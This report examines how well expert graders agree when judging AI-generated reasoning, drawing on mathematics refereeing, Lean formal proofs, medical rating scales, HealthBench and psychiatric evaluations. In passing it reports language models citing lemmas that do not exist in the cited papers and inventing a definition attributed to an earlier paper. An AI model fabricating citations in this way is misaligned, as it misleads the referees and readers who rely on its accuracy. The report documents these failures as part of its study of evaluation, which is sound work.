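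How complete a solution must be also depends on the problem. One First Proof problem asked for the probabilities p for which a weighted sum of biased coin flips reaches its average value with probability at least p. The best solution ruled out most large values of p and proved the result for two infinite families of smaller ones, but left the rest open. All three referees asked only for minor revisions. The problem's contributors had not settled every case either, and they suspected that doing so would be about as hard as a famous conjecture that has been open for almost forty years. A partial solution to a problem in metric geometry also made non-trivial progress, but it was rejected because the contributor had a full proof. A grader who saw only the problems and solutions could easily have treated both alike.

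The Open Proof Corpus (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 proofs written by language models, labels each proof as correct or incorrect. With only these two labels, graders cannot disagree over whether a proof is "flawless" or needs "minor revisions", but they must still decide whether a proof with a repairable gap counts as correct. The label does not show which borderline proofs had such a gap.

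### Results that the referee has to recognise

Researchers usually cite earlier theorems in their proofs, and a referee has to know whether those theorems exist, whether the author has stated them correctly and whether they apply to the case in hand. Some *IMProofBench* graders had doubted genuine theorems, but the First Proof reports contain many examples of faulty citations that sound right and that a grader might accept.

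In one solution about a random differential equation, the system had to show that a property called absolute continuity held from every starting point. It cited a theorem that guarantees this only for almost every starting point. The theorem allows a set of exceptions that is too small to affect averages but still invalidates the proof. All three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error, and two non-experts could have agreed that the proof was correct.

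False citations can be harder to catch than false equations because the evidence lies outside the text. For the coin-flip problem, two systems based their proofs on lemmas that the cited papers did not contain. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to one of these lemmas and pointed out that a slightly weaker version would amount to a form of an open conjecture. Another system invented a definition and attributed it to a paper that predated the general concept. Nobody could have discovered this by checking each inference, since deductions from a false definition may be valid.

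First Proof's referees therefore agreed partly because they were matched to the problems. The contributors suggested people who knew the relevant literature, and at least one referee had apparently written the paper that a solution failed to cite. Such a panel is expensive, and a company grading thousands of proofs on many subjects is unlikely to assemble one for each proof. Its graders will more often have to choose between looking up a theorem and trusting it, and how they choose could affect their agreement as much as their mathematical ability does.

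Specialists miss errors too, even in their own papers. Barkallah and colleagues assembled a second benchmark from 100 mathematics papers whose authors corrected a total of 109 errors after release.

### What a machine check settles

Mathematicians can avoid many of these disputes by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects a proof with any gap, even one an informed reader could fill, and any cited theorem must already be in the library or be proved. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the stated axioms, so referees have no reason to dispute the proof's validity.

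When Lean has checked a proof, mathematicians may still have to decide whether the formal statement is the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets the word "positive" when translating it into Lean, a model could refute the translated statement in one line, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept the refutation, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

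Mistranslation is a practical concern. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) records four Lean submissions for one conjecture. One was correct and complete, but two had not formalised the theorem's statement. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a translation could make invalid mathematics provable by changing its meaning. Researchers try to detect such changes by testing whether the two versions imply each other or by having language models compare them, but neither method is as certain as the kernel's own checks.

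Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, and that 42% came with complete Lean proofs. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this normally takes much less time than refereeing the proof, because the reader needs to study only the definitions and the final statement. Experts should also agree on it more easily, though a statement that rests on many new definitions could still take a specialist some time.

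A formal proof may cover less than the accompanying paper. Jiang and colleagues examined a group of OpenAI results about the volumes of convex bodies, which are shapes without dents or holes. The Lean files covered selected geometric bounds and the cases where they are exact, but not a set of related inequalities for functions. A referee of the whole paper would still have to check the prose proofs of those inequalities. OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts from the release after a shared sign error invalidated a construction they relied on. A kernel would reject a proof containing such an error only if the formalisation included that construction.

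Readers also need to know how a Lean proof was checked. An author can write "sorry" in a Lean file to mark a missing proof, and Lean will provisionally treat the claim as established. Jiang and colleagues cite audits in which proofs with hidden assumptions of this kind passed a simpler check that compiled the file and searched its text. Checking which axioms the finished proof uses reveals these assumptions. This doesn't require mathematical judgement, unlike deciding what the theorem should say.

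Formal validity doesn't establish that a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing papers that the maintainer of a database of Erdős problems did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Even a flawless Lean proof of each result would not have made the announcement true. Mathematicians who accept the same formal proof may also disagree about whether it contains an interesting idea, and a proof checker can't resolve that disagreement.

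Until recently, the main reason not to formalise everything was the time and effort it took. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that formalising research mathematics could take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. The time has since fallen sharply in some cases. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If this becomes routine, mathematicians could spend far less time looking for gaps in AI proofs and more time checking statements.

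Formal checking would help less with reasoning traces. A trace contains guesses, plans and abandoned calculations, most of which have no formal counterpart. A developer could check a model's final theorem in Lean and still not know whether step 12 of its trace was sound, or whether the model had repaired a mistake there. A doctor also cannot use the method to judge whether a symptom makes one diagnosis more likely than another, because there is no agreed set of axioms from which the answer follows.

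## Clinicians rating the reasoning of medical models on scales

In medicine, researchers usually ask specialists to score a model's reasoning on a numerical scale instead of accepting or rejecting it. A scale suits clinical work, where a diagnosis may be right but thinly supported, and a sound treatment plan may leave out one useful test. But each doctor has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Agreement coefficients in these studies range from below zero to about 0.9, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the scoring.

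Typically, two to four doctors read a model's work on a few cases and score several qualities, such as coherence and usefulness, from 1 to 5. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed this pattern to test a system in which several AI agents debate a diagnosis. Two doctors, both co-authors, read 12 pairs of reasoning traces. One trace in each pair summarised the agents' debate, and the other came from a single model that reasoned step by step. The doctors trusted the new system's trace more in 66.7% of cases and the single model's in 16.7%.

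You et al. report no agreement figure with these results, but their percentages show some disagreement. The physicians found factual errors in 37.5% of the new system's traces, or 9 of 24 judgements. Each of the 12 traces received two judgements, so the odd total means that the physicians disagreed about at least one trace, and possibly as many as nine.

Studies often omit agreement figures. In *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, four neurologists independently scored models' diagnoses and treatment plans for Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The researchers did not compute agreement, citing the small number of reviewers. But two raters are enough to compute a kappa or an ICC, and even an imprecise figure would have been more useful to readers than none.

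### An instrument made for doctors' notes

Many researchers write their own scales, but some borrow Revised-IDEA, which medical educators use to grade the reasoning in clinicians' notes. It is scored out of 10 and has four parts: a summary that interprets the patient's case, a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading one, and a justification of the alternatives. According to *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, researchers increasingly use it to grade models. You et al. drew on it for their scales.

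In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, raters apply parts of the instrument to hospital admission notes. They give the list of diagnoses 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on whether the doctor has ranked specific diseases by priority. A category such as "cardiac" is not specific enough. The researchers wanted to automate the scoring and expected AI models to have trouble telling the explanation of the leading diagnosis from that of the alternatives, so they merged the two into one score. To check reliability, two people scored the same 76 notes.

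These criteria make sense for assessing a busy doctor, who may have considered three diseases but written down only one. They may be less useful for assessing a language model, which readily produces a ranked list with a reason beside each entry. A model could earn points for a well-organised note even if its ranking was poor.

A pass mark can also turn small differences between raters into large differences in their pass rates. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* (2024) used Revised-IDEA to compare GPT-4 with doctors training in rheumatology. The median score was 7.0 for the doctors, 7.5 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for a version of GPT-4 the researchers had trained for the task. A score of 7 or more counted as "high", and 64 of the 100 human scores reached it. But the middle half of the human scores lay between 6.5 and 7.5, so a rater half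 a point stricter could have moved many of them below 7.

### One specialist's score and the panel's average

*Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026), a nephrology study, divided clinical reasoning more finely than most studies. Four kidney specialists together chose difficult published cases, and nine went into the final analysis. Four models worked through each case in nine steps as new information arrived, from summarising the patient's problem to planning for a sudden deterioration. The same specialists then scored the answers without knowing which model had written them, giving 0 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a reasonable but suboptimal one and 2 for a correct one.

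The ICC was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.46. This is low, even though the specialists knew the cases well and had only three marks to choose from. It is also the ICC for the average of all four specialists' scores. The reliability of one specialist's score is lower, about 0.12 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The same conversion lowers the figures from two other studies that report only ICCs for averaged scores.

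| Who scored the reasoning | Raters | Panel ICC | Implied ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney specialists | 4 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Radiologists | 3 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Physiotherapists | 5 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

For *Intelligence without intuition*, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) had three models diagnose and plan treatment for five patients with low-back pain. Five physiotherapists scored the 45 outputs from 0 to 10 on five qualities. They read the models' summaries of their own reasoning because the raw traces were not available for every model. Agreement was highest on relevance, with a panel ICC of 0.30, and lowest on conceptual reasoning, at 0.00. This version of the ICC ignores consistent differences in strictness, so one consistently harsh rater could not have caused the low agreement.

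Conceptual reasoning was the study's main measure and had the most explicit instructions. It covered skills such as forming a working hypothesis and justifying tests or treatments, with bands running from "beginner" to "proficient". In each of the three tasks, 20% of its scores were missing, which is what would happen if one of the five raters had left it blank throughout. The statistical test for the treatment plans fits this explanation, since it used 20 sets of scores rather than the 25 that five raters and five patients would have produced. A rater who skips a quality may have found it impossible to score, and the ICC does not record this form of disagreement.

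### Scores bunched near the top

Knauer and colleagues suggest that their raters' scores reflected physiotherapists' frequent disagreement about low-back pain. The narrow range of scores probably mattered too. The median was 8 or 9 for every model, task and quality, and no model received a score below 4. If all 45 outputs were about equally good, small differences in taste would bring the ICC close to zero. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by including some deliberately bad treatment plans. If the raters had agreed that those were worse, this would have shown that they shared a standard, even if they could not rank the good plans.

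Scores were also close to the maximum in a much larger study from Kenya. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues collected questions that nurses had written about realistic patients. Five models and a group of Kenyan doctors answered 507 of them. Six family physicians, working in pairs, graded whole responses rather than reasoning traces. They gave scores from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including logical structure, completeness and the risk of harm.

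Weighted kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers, depending on the model and the quality being rated, and from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers, whose scores varied more on several qualities. On avoiding demographic bias, the doctors' answers averaged 4.86 and the models' averaged between 4.91 and 4.94. Nearly every answer scored 5, so the kappa paradox could explain a low kappa for that quality.

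The rules for settling disagreements removed most of this variation from the final scores. If the two physicians differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer, and a third decided if they could not agree. If they differed by one point, Mwaniki and colleagues kept the lower score. An answer that received a 4 and a 5 therefore got the same final score as one that received two 4s.

The highest agreement on clinical reasoning came from a study whose scores were not bunched in this way. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave two models the histories and photographs of 200 patients with rare diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Two oral medicine specialists independently rated the reasoning in each response as poor, acceptable or good. Before they discussed their differences, their weighted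 kappa was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.94). That is higher than the 0.691 in MedPRMBench, where physicians started from the same machine-written labels.

After the specialists settled their differences, their final ratings of the 400 responses were 202 good, 194 acceptable and only four poor. They were in effect choosing between two labels of almost equal frequency, which is the most favourable case for kappa. The task was also narrow. Every patient had one of four diseases, and the models had been given the list, so the specialists could look for the same few distinguishing signs in each response. A kidney specialist judging a plan for a patient who may deteriorate in several ways has far more to consider. The result from Abou-Bakr and colleagues is good evidence that specialists can agree on reasoning within a small, well-defined problem, but it would be surprising if agreement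 were as high in general medicine.

### Qualities that overlap

Researchers often have doctors score many qualities separately, but doctors may not be able to distinguish between them. The Kenyan physicians gave separate marks for following guidelines, medical accuracy, missing information, the likelihood of harm and the severity of harm. Suppose a model advises a nurse about a feverish baby and omits a danger sign. One physician might deduct points for missing information and another for likely harm. Their scores would then disagree on both qualities, even though they found the same fault and may consider it equally serious. Mwaniki and colleagues published nothing that shows how often this happened, but it could have contributed to the low kappas.

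Agreement about reasoning can also look better than it is when judgments of the reasoning overlap with judgments of the diagnosis. The oral medicine specialists agreed with a kappa of 0.912 on whether each response identified the key diagnostic features. They found that one model did so in 92.0% of cases and the other in 86.0%, exactly the shares that each model diagnosed correctly. If the specialists credited a response whenever its diagnosis was right, their agreement on features was mostly agreement on the diagnosis. They were more discriminating about reasoning quality, rating only 61.0% and 40.0% of the two models' responses good.

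### Seniority and shared training

Doctors with different amounts of experience may want different things from an explanation. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists with 1, 5 and 10 years of experience scored the "authenticity" of reasoning about thyroid lumps, meaning how clinically plausible and realistic it seemed. They scored a random sample of 240 responses by four models, on a scale that ran up to 5 for highly realistic reasoning.

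The radiologists' scores differed significantly for only one model, Grok-3. The junior radiologist gave it a median of 5.0, while the radiologist with five years' experience gave it 3.5 and the most senior gave it 4.0. For every other model, the three medians were within half a point of one another, so the junior radiologist was not more generous in general.

Length is a possible reason. Grok-3's reasoning about standard ultrasound descriptions had a median of 3,376 words, compared with 144 for OpenAI's o3. A doctor in the first year of practice might value seeing every feature explained, while an experienced one might find the same text laboured and notice its hedging about a harmless lump. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and with one radiologist at each level they could not separate the effect of experience from one person's taste. The most senior radiologist also gave higher scores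 than the one in the middle, so the scores did not fall steadily with seniority.

Zhang and colleagues describe the panel ICC of 0.634 as good, though the usual guideline would class it as moderate, and its confidence interval runs from 0.330 to 0.810. Agreement was highest for DeepSeek-R1, at 0.787, and lower for o3, whose short explanations often skipped intermediate steps. Radiologists may have judged those gaps differently, with one assuming that the model had made the obvious inference and another treating the omission as a fault.

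Raters from the same institution may agree more because they learned similar habits and see similar patients, but a shared workplace does not guarantee agreement. All five physiotherapists lectured at the same Austrian university, held master's degrees and had more than five years' experience in the field, yet their agreement was the lowest of the three panels.

### Judging mental-health reasoning

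Laboratory results can seldom settle disputes about mental-health cases, so one would expect low agreement among clinicians. The two main studies report very different figures, largely because their questions and statistics differed.

In *MIRAMIND*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two evaluators score 100 reasoning traces from 0 to 2. One was a counsellor with more than 3,000 hours of practice, and the other had training in psychological measurement. Their raw agreement before discussion was 92% on whether the technical terms were necessary, 86% on how informative the steps were, 85% on logical coherence and 83% on whether every step was needed.

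Xiao and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure for the two evaluators' agreement, so these percentages are hard to interpret. If each evaluator had given 80% of the traces the top mark and the rest the middle mark, an agreement of 85% would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.53. The counsellor had also written the guidelines and worked through examples with the second evaluator before scoring, so although the two scored independently, the second had already learned the counsellor's standard.

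Many of the two evaluators' disagreements were over small points. In one case, a footballer who had played well described the match as a "terrible game", and the model had to name the error in the player's thinking. Both evaluators accepted the model's answer. But its reasoning repeated the phrase "bad game", and one evaluator took a point off for coherence because the model seemed to treat the player's opinion as fact. The other thought the model was only reporting the player's view.

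For another part of the project, two psychiatrists scored model-written summaries of medical research, which are not reasoning traces. Each then checked the other's scores on a sample of 120 summaries, and they disagreed on 16, an agreement of 87%. The checking psychiatrist could see the score already given, so anchoring may have raised this figure, which looks similar to the evaluators'.

Agreement was far lower in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026). The study tested models on following cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine the thoughts behind their distress. At each turn of a conversation, a model drafted three replies and chose one to send. One reply acknowledged the person's feelings, one asked questions about the belief behind them, and one offered another way of seeing the situation. Eight reviewers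 said whether they would keep the chosen reply, preferred one of the other two or liked none of them. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.024 and 0.123 for the three models, close to chance.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that judging which therapeutic reply is appropriate is inherently subjective, but their evidence is too limited to show that practising therapists would disagree as much as these reviewers did. The reviewers included graduate students, a computer scientist and people from industry, and they read only one conversation per model. They also had to pick a favourite, so two therapists who would be content with either reply could still choose differently every time.

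The reviewers agreed somewhat more on which approach a reply used, though not consistently. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.01 for acknowledgement in one model's replies to 0.43 for questioning in another's. Questions are easy to spot, whereas almost any sympathetic sentence could count as acknowledging someone's feelings. Both sets of judgements concerned the replies a user would see, not the reasoning traces the models wrote before them.

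### Significant differences without agreement on cases

In the nephrology study, the models' average scores differed significantly even though the specialists agreed poorly on individual answers. This can happen because a rater's lapses and preferences push some scores up and others down, and much of this effect cancels out when many answers are averaged.

Suppose two doctors each read 100 answers from model A and 100 from model B. Each doctor approves 80 of A's answers and 60 of B's, but within each model's answers their approvals are unrelated, so they agree only as often as chance predicts and kappa is 0. Combining all 200 answers raises kappa only to about 0.05. Yet both doctors prefer model A, and if the models were equally good, either doctor would see a gap this large only about once in 500 comparisons.

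The averages may be enough for a hospital choosing between the two models. A developer would find it harder to pick the best individual answers for training a model, because the second doctor would rate the first doctor's picks about the same as a random sample. A system meant to alert staff to unsound reasoning about a particular patient would have the same problem.

Averages can also mislead when raters share a preference unrelated to reasoning. In Kenya, the models scored between 4.30 and 4.73 for logical structure, against 2.96 for the doctors, a gap far too large to come from random scoring. But the doctors' answers had a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. The doctors were advising a nurse and could assume some medical knowledge, whereas the researchers had told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge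 that the six physicians who rated the answers may have guessed which came from models. If all six liked long, orderly answers, adding more cases would make the difference more statistically significant but not a better measure of reasoning.

A significance test also assumes that the scores are independent. Yano and colleagues collected 324 scores for each model, but the scores covered only nine patients. An error about a patient in the first step may lower a model's scores in the next eight, so the evidence is weaker than 324 independent scores would be. The therapy study has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Reviewers kept 57.5% of one model's chosen replies and 22.2% of another's, but they read only one conversation from each, so the difference may be due to the conversations as much as to the models.

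Unreliable scores can also hide a real difference. Knauer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among their three models in conceptual reasoning, where the raters' ICC was zero. The models may have been equally good, but scores that noisy could easily have hidden a moderate difference.

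## Where the disagreement comes from

Agreement figures show how often graders differ but seldom why. This report has already mentioned some causes, such as exploratory reasoning in physics traces and cited theorems that a mathematician does not recognise. Researchers looked for causes directly in two medical studies from 2026. One team estimated how much each possible source contributed to the variation in a very large set of grades, and the other interviewed psychiatrists about the scores they gave. The doctors in both studies graded whole responses rather than reasoning traces, so the sizes of the effects may be different for traces. The same kinds of cause probably apply, because anyone who grades a trace also has to apply a general criterion to a particular text.

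### Dividing up the variation in HealthBench

HealthBench is a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing chatbots. To check how consistent the grading was, physicians read a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, such as referring emergencies or asking for missing information, and recorded whether the response met it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a response and one of 34 criteria, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders.

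The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so by chance alone they would have disagreed on about 35%. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36.

To find the source of the variation, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model in which each grade, 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", is a sum of four parts:

grade = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

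The leniency term would vary a lot if some physicians passed far more responses than others, and the second term would vary a lot if some criteria were much easier to meet than others. The remainder is whatever neither term explains.

| Source of variation in the grades | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Harsh and lenient physicians cause little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with outlying grading patterns, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Badly written criteria do not explain much of it either. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether a response passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed about it.

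The 81.8% remainder includes real differences in quality between responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the response. If one response gives sound advice and another gives dangerous advice, the difference between their grades is part of the remainder even when both physicians agree on each grade.

A rough calculation can separate disagreement between physicians from differences between cases. With yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two graders disagree. Two physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so that variance is about 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total. Differences in leniency account for about two percentage points of that 60%. Disputes about how a criterion applies to a particular response, together with lapses of attention, would then make up about 58% of the total variance, and differences between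 cases on which the physicians agreed would make up about 23%.

Even on this lower estimate, most of the disagreement is specific to the case and hard to predict. A model that used features such as response length and the wording of the criterion identified disputed cases only slightly better than chance. When a language model sorted the conversations into 26 medical specialties, no two specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed.

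### Borderline responses and missing information

One of the two features that did make a detectable difference was the quality of the response, which Borgohain and Mariathas measured by how often physicians passed it. In their fitted curve, disagreement is highest for responses of middling quality and lower for the best and worst. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below half.

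Part of this pattern is arithmetic. When two physicians grade a case, a 50% pass rate means they disagreed, and a rate of 0% or 100% means they agreed. To reduce this effect, the researchers left out the case's own grades when measuring quality. The curve then explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%, but remained statistically significant. Borderline work is understandably the hardest to agree on, and reasoning traces are probably no exception. An agreement figure therefore depends partly on how many borderline items the researchers included.

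The other feature was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some left out relevant facts or were ambiguously worded. A follow-up question to the user could have cleared these up. Others raised medical questions with no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement compared with no uncertainty |
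|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child but does not mention the child's weight. One physician might pass a response that gives the usual range, while another might think the model should have asked for the weight first. Each has assumed something different about the child. If the parent instead asks about a treatment with mixed evidence, both physicians can agree that a good response should say that the evidence is mixed.

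Medical uncertainty made no difference to how often physicians disagreed, which is perhaps the most surprising result in the analysis because doctors often blame it for their disagreements. However, the physicians may have graded the three groups of conversations on different criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas do not appear to have adjusted for this. That could skew the comparison, since disagreement was more common on criteria about seeking context (30.0%) than on those about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). The three groups also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing information to every conversation would leave most disagreements unresolved.

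Graders of reasoning traces face similar gaps when a question is underspecified, as with the ill-defined physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues dropped.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Psychologists have names for the different ways in which professionals vary. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate bias, the average error, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to radiation oncology, gives their formulas:

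total error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is variation in graders' average severity. One mathematician might fail more proofs than a colleague, whatever the subject. Pattern noise is variation in how individual graders respond to particular cases. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) divides pattern noise into stable pattern noise and occasion noise. Stable pattern noise recurs whenever a grader meets the same kind of case, as when an otherwise lenient mathematician always fails proofs that cite a theorem without a reference. Occasion noise comes from passing influences such as fatigue, so the same mathematician might miss an error late in the afternoon that they would have noticed in the morning.

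In HealthBench, the 2.4% attributed to the physician is level noise, or differences in how strict physicians are on average. The case-specific disagreement combines stable pattern noise (physicians' consistent differences in how they judge particular cases) and occasion noise (variation in one physician's grades from one time to another). The proportions are unknown because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could be 20% to 40% of the case-specific disagreement, but they extrapolate from pathology.

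Doctors can be inconsistent with themselves. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons considered the same 19 cases twice. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who re-read biopsies they had already diagnosed gave the same result for 92% of invasive breast cancers, 84% of early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells. The last group is the borderline one, which fits the HealthBench finding that disagreement peaks in the middle.

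### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, used a much smaller panel but asked its members to explain their scores. Three certified psychiatrists graded 360 responses from four models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences.

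Agreement was still poor on every quality.

| Quality | ICC for one psychiatrist | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
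| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

The psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, but most on psychosis and suicide, where a mistake would be most dangerous. On average, their scores lay 0.602 points from the panel's mean when a response risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 when it risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 when it was about attention-deficit disorder. The gap between the suicide and attention-deficit responses is statistically significant, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

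The lowest agreement was on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI system. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but alpha can also be negative when some graders are consistently stricter than others. For example, three graders who always gave 4, 3 and 2 respectively would have an alpha of about −0.5, although none of them ever reversed another's ranking. This happens because alpha compares the graders' disagreement with the disagreement between randomly paired scores, and some of those pairs come from the same grader and so match.

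The strictest psychiatrist, C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, while the most lenient, A, mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. The psychiatrists differ mainly in how strictly they score overall, and the gap is much larger than the one among the HealthBench physicians, who answered narrower yes-or-no questions. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average would remove the gap, but they still wouldn't agree, because C's scores hardly varied.

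In interviews after the grading, expert C said that a response had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few responses did. C reasoned that a chatbot cannot determine how isolated its user is or what help is available. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

Jafari and colleagues found a coherent outlook behind each psychiatrist's scores. Psychiatrist A put safety first and was fairly satisfied with any response that avoided direct harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would stay engaged and seek help, and so considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and applied the strictest standards. The researchers conclude that the three disagreed on principle, and that more calibration would have produced conformity rather than better judgement.

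The evidence is convincing for boundaries, because C's stated rule predicts C's scores. It is weaker for the other qualities, because the psychiatrists described their outlooks after finishing, to researchers who were looking for explanations of the patterns in the data, and people can make their decisions sound more consistent than they were. One supporting argument also depends on a scale that the paper describes inconsistently. Jafari and colleagues say that C's high harm scores, averaging above 4.7, fit C's low opinion of the responses. But they also define all eight scales as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which would mean that C saw very little harm.

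### Clinicians who agreed about suicide risk

Mental-health specialists sometimes agree more closely than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a set of simulated conversations and grading rules for checking how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Clinicians graded the conversations independently, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

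| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies on many conditions | 90 simulated conversations testing responses to suicide risk |
| Graders | Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different backgrounds | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company, three per conversation |
| Scale | Eight qualities, each scored from 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, each placed in one of four categories |
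| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Alpha over all the scores | 0.147 | 0.77 |

The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items instead of turning a general impression into a number, and the most serious fault they recorded determined the category. One such fault was failing to clarify whether the user was having suicidal thoughts. A reader can usually check for that by looking for the question in the transcript, but nothing in a transcript settles whether to score its empathy 3 or 4.

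The graders were also more alike. All six worked for Spring Health, a mental-health company whose staff also ran the study, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared training and policies may have raised agreement. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical outlook and the patients they treated. The two studies differ in so many ways that we cannot tell how much of the gap in agreement is due to the form.

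The 0.77 is also higher because it combines the five dimensions. Clinicians recorded a serious failure to confirm the risk in more than half of their ratings on that dimension, but a serious failure to detect it in only 1.5%. Two clinicians who always gave each dimension its usual category would therefore have agreed more often than the formula expects by chance. But the psychiatrists' 0.147 is also a combined figure, so combining dimensions does not explain the difference between the studies.

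Of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, 63 were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which are opposite ends of the quality scale. Such splits are more likely because the worst fault decides the grade, so two people who agree on everything except one serious item can give opposite grades.

VERA-MH has a rule for the question that divided the psychiatrists. It rates a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Under this rule, A and C would have had to give the omission the same grade. C might still have believed that it was unacceptable, but the grades would no longer have shown this.

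### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers interpret results like these in opposite ways. Some treat disagreement as error, caused by graders missing a fact, misunderstanding the instructions or losing concentration, and try to reduce it with clearer rules, better training and adjudication. Others treat it as information about the item or the graders' values, which is lost when grades are averaged or adjudicated into a single label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum between these views, counting disagreement as noise when it obscures a true label and as signal when graders have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

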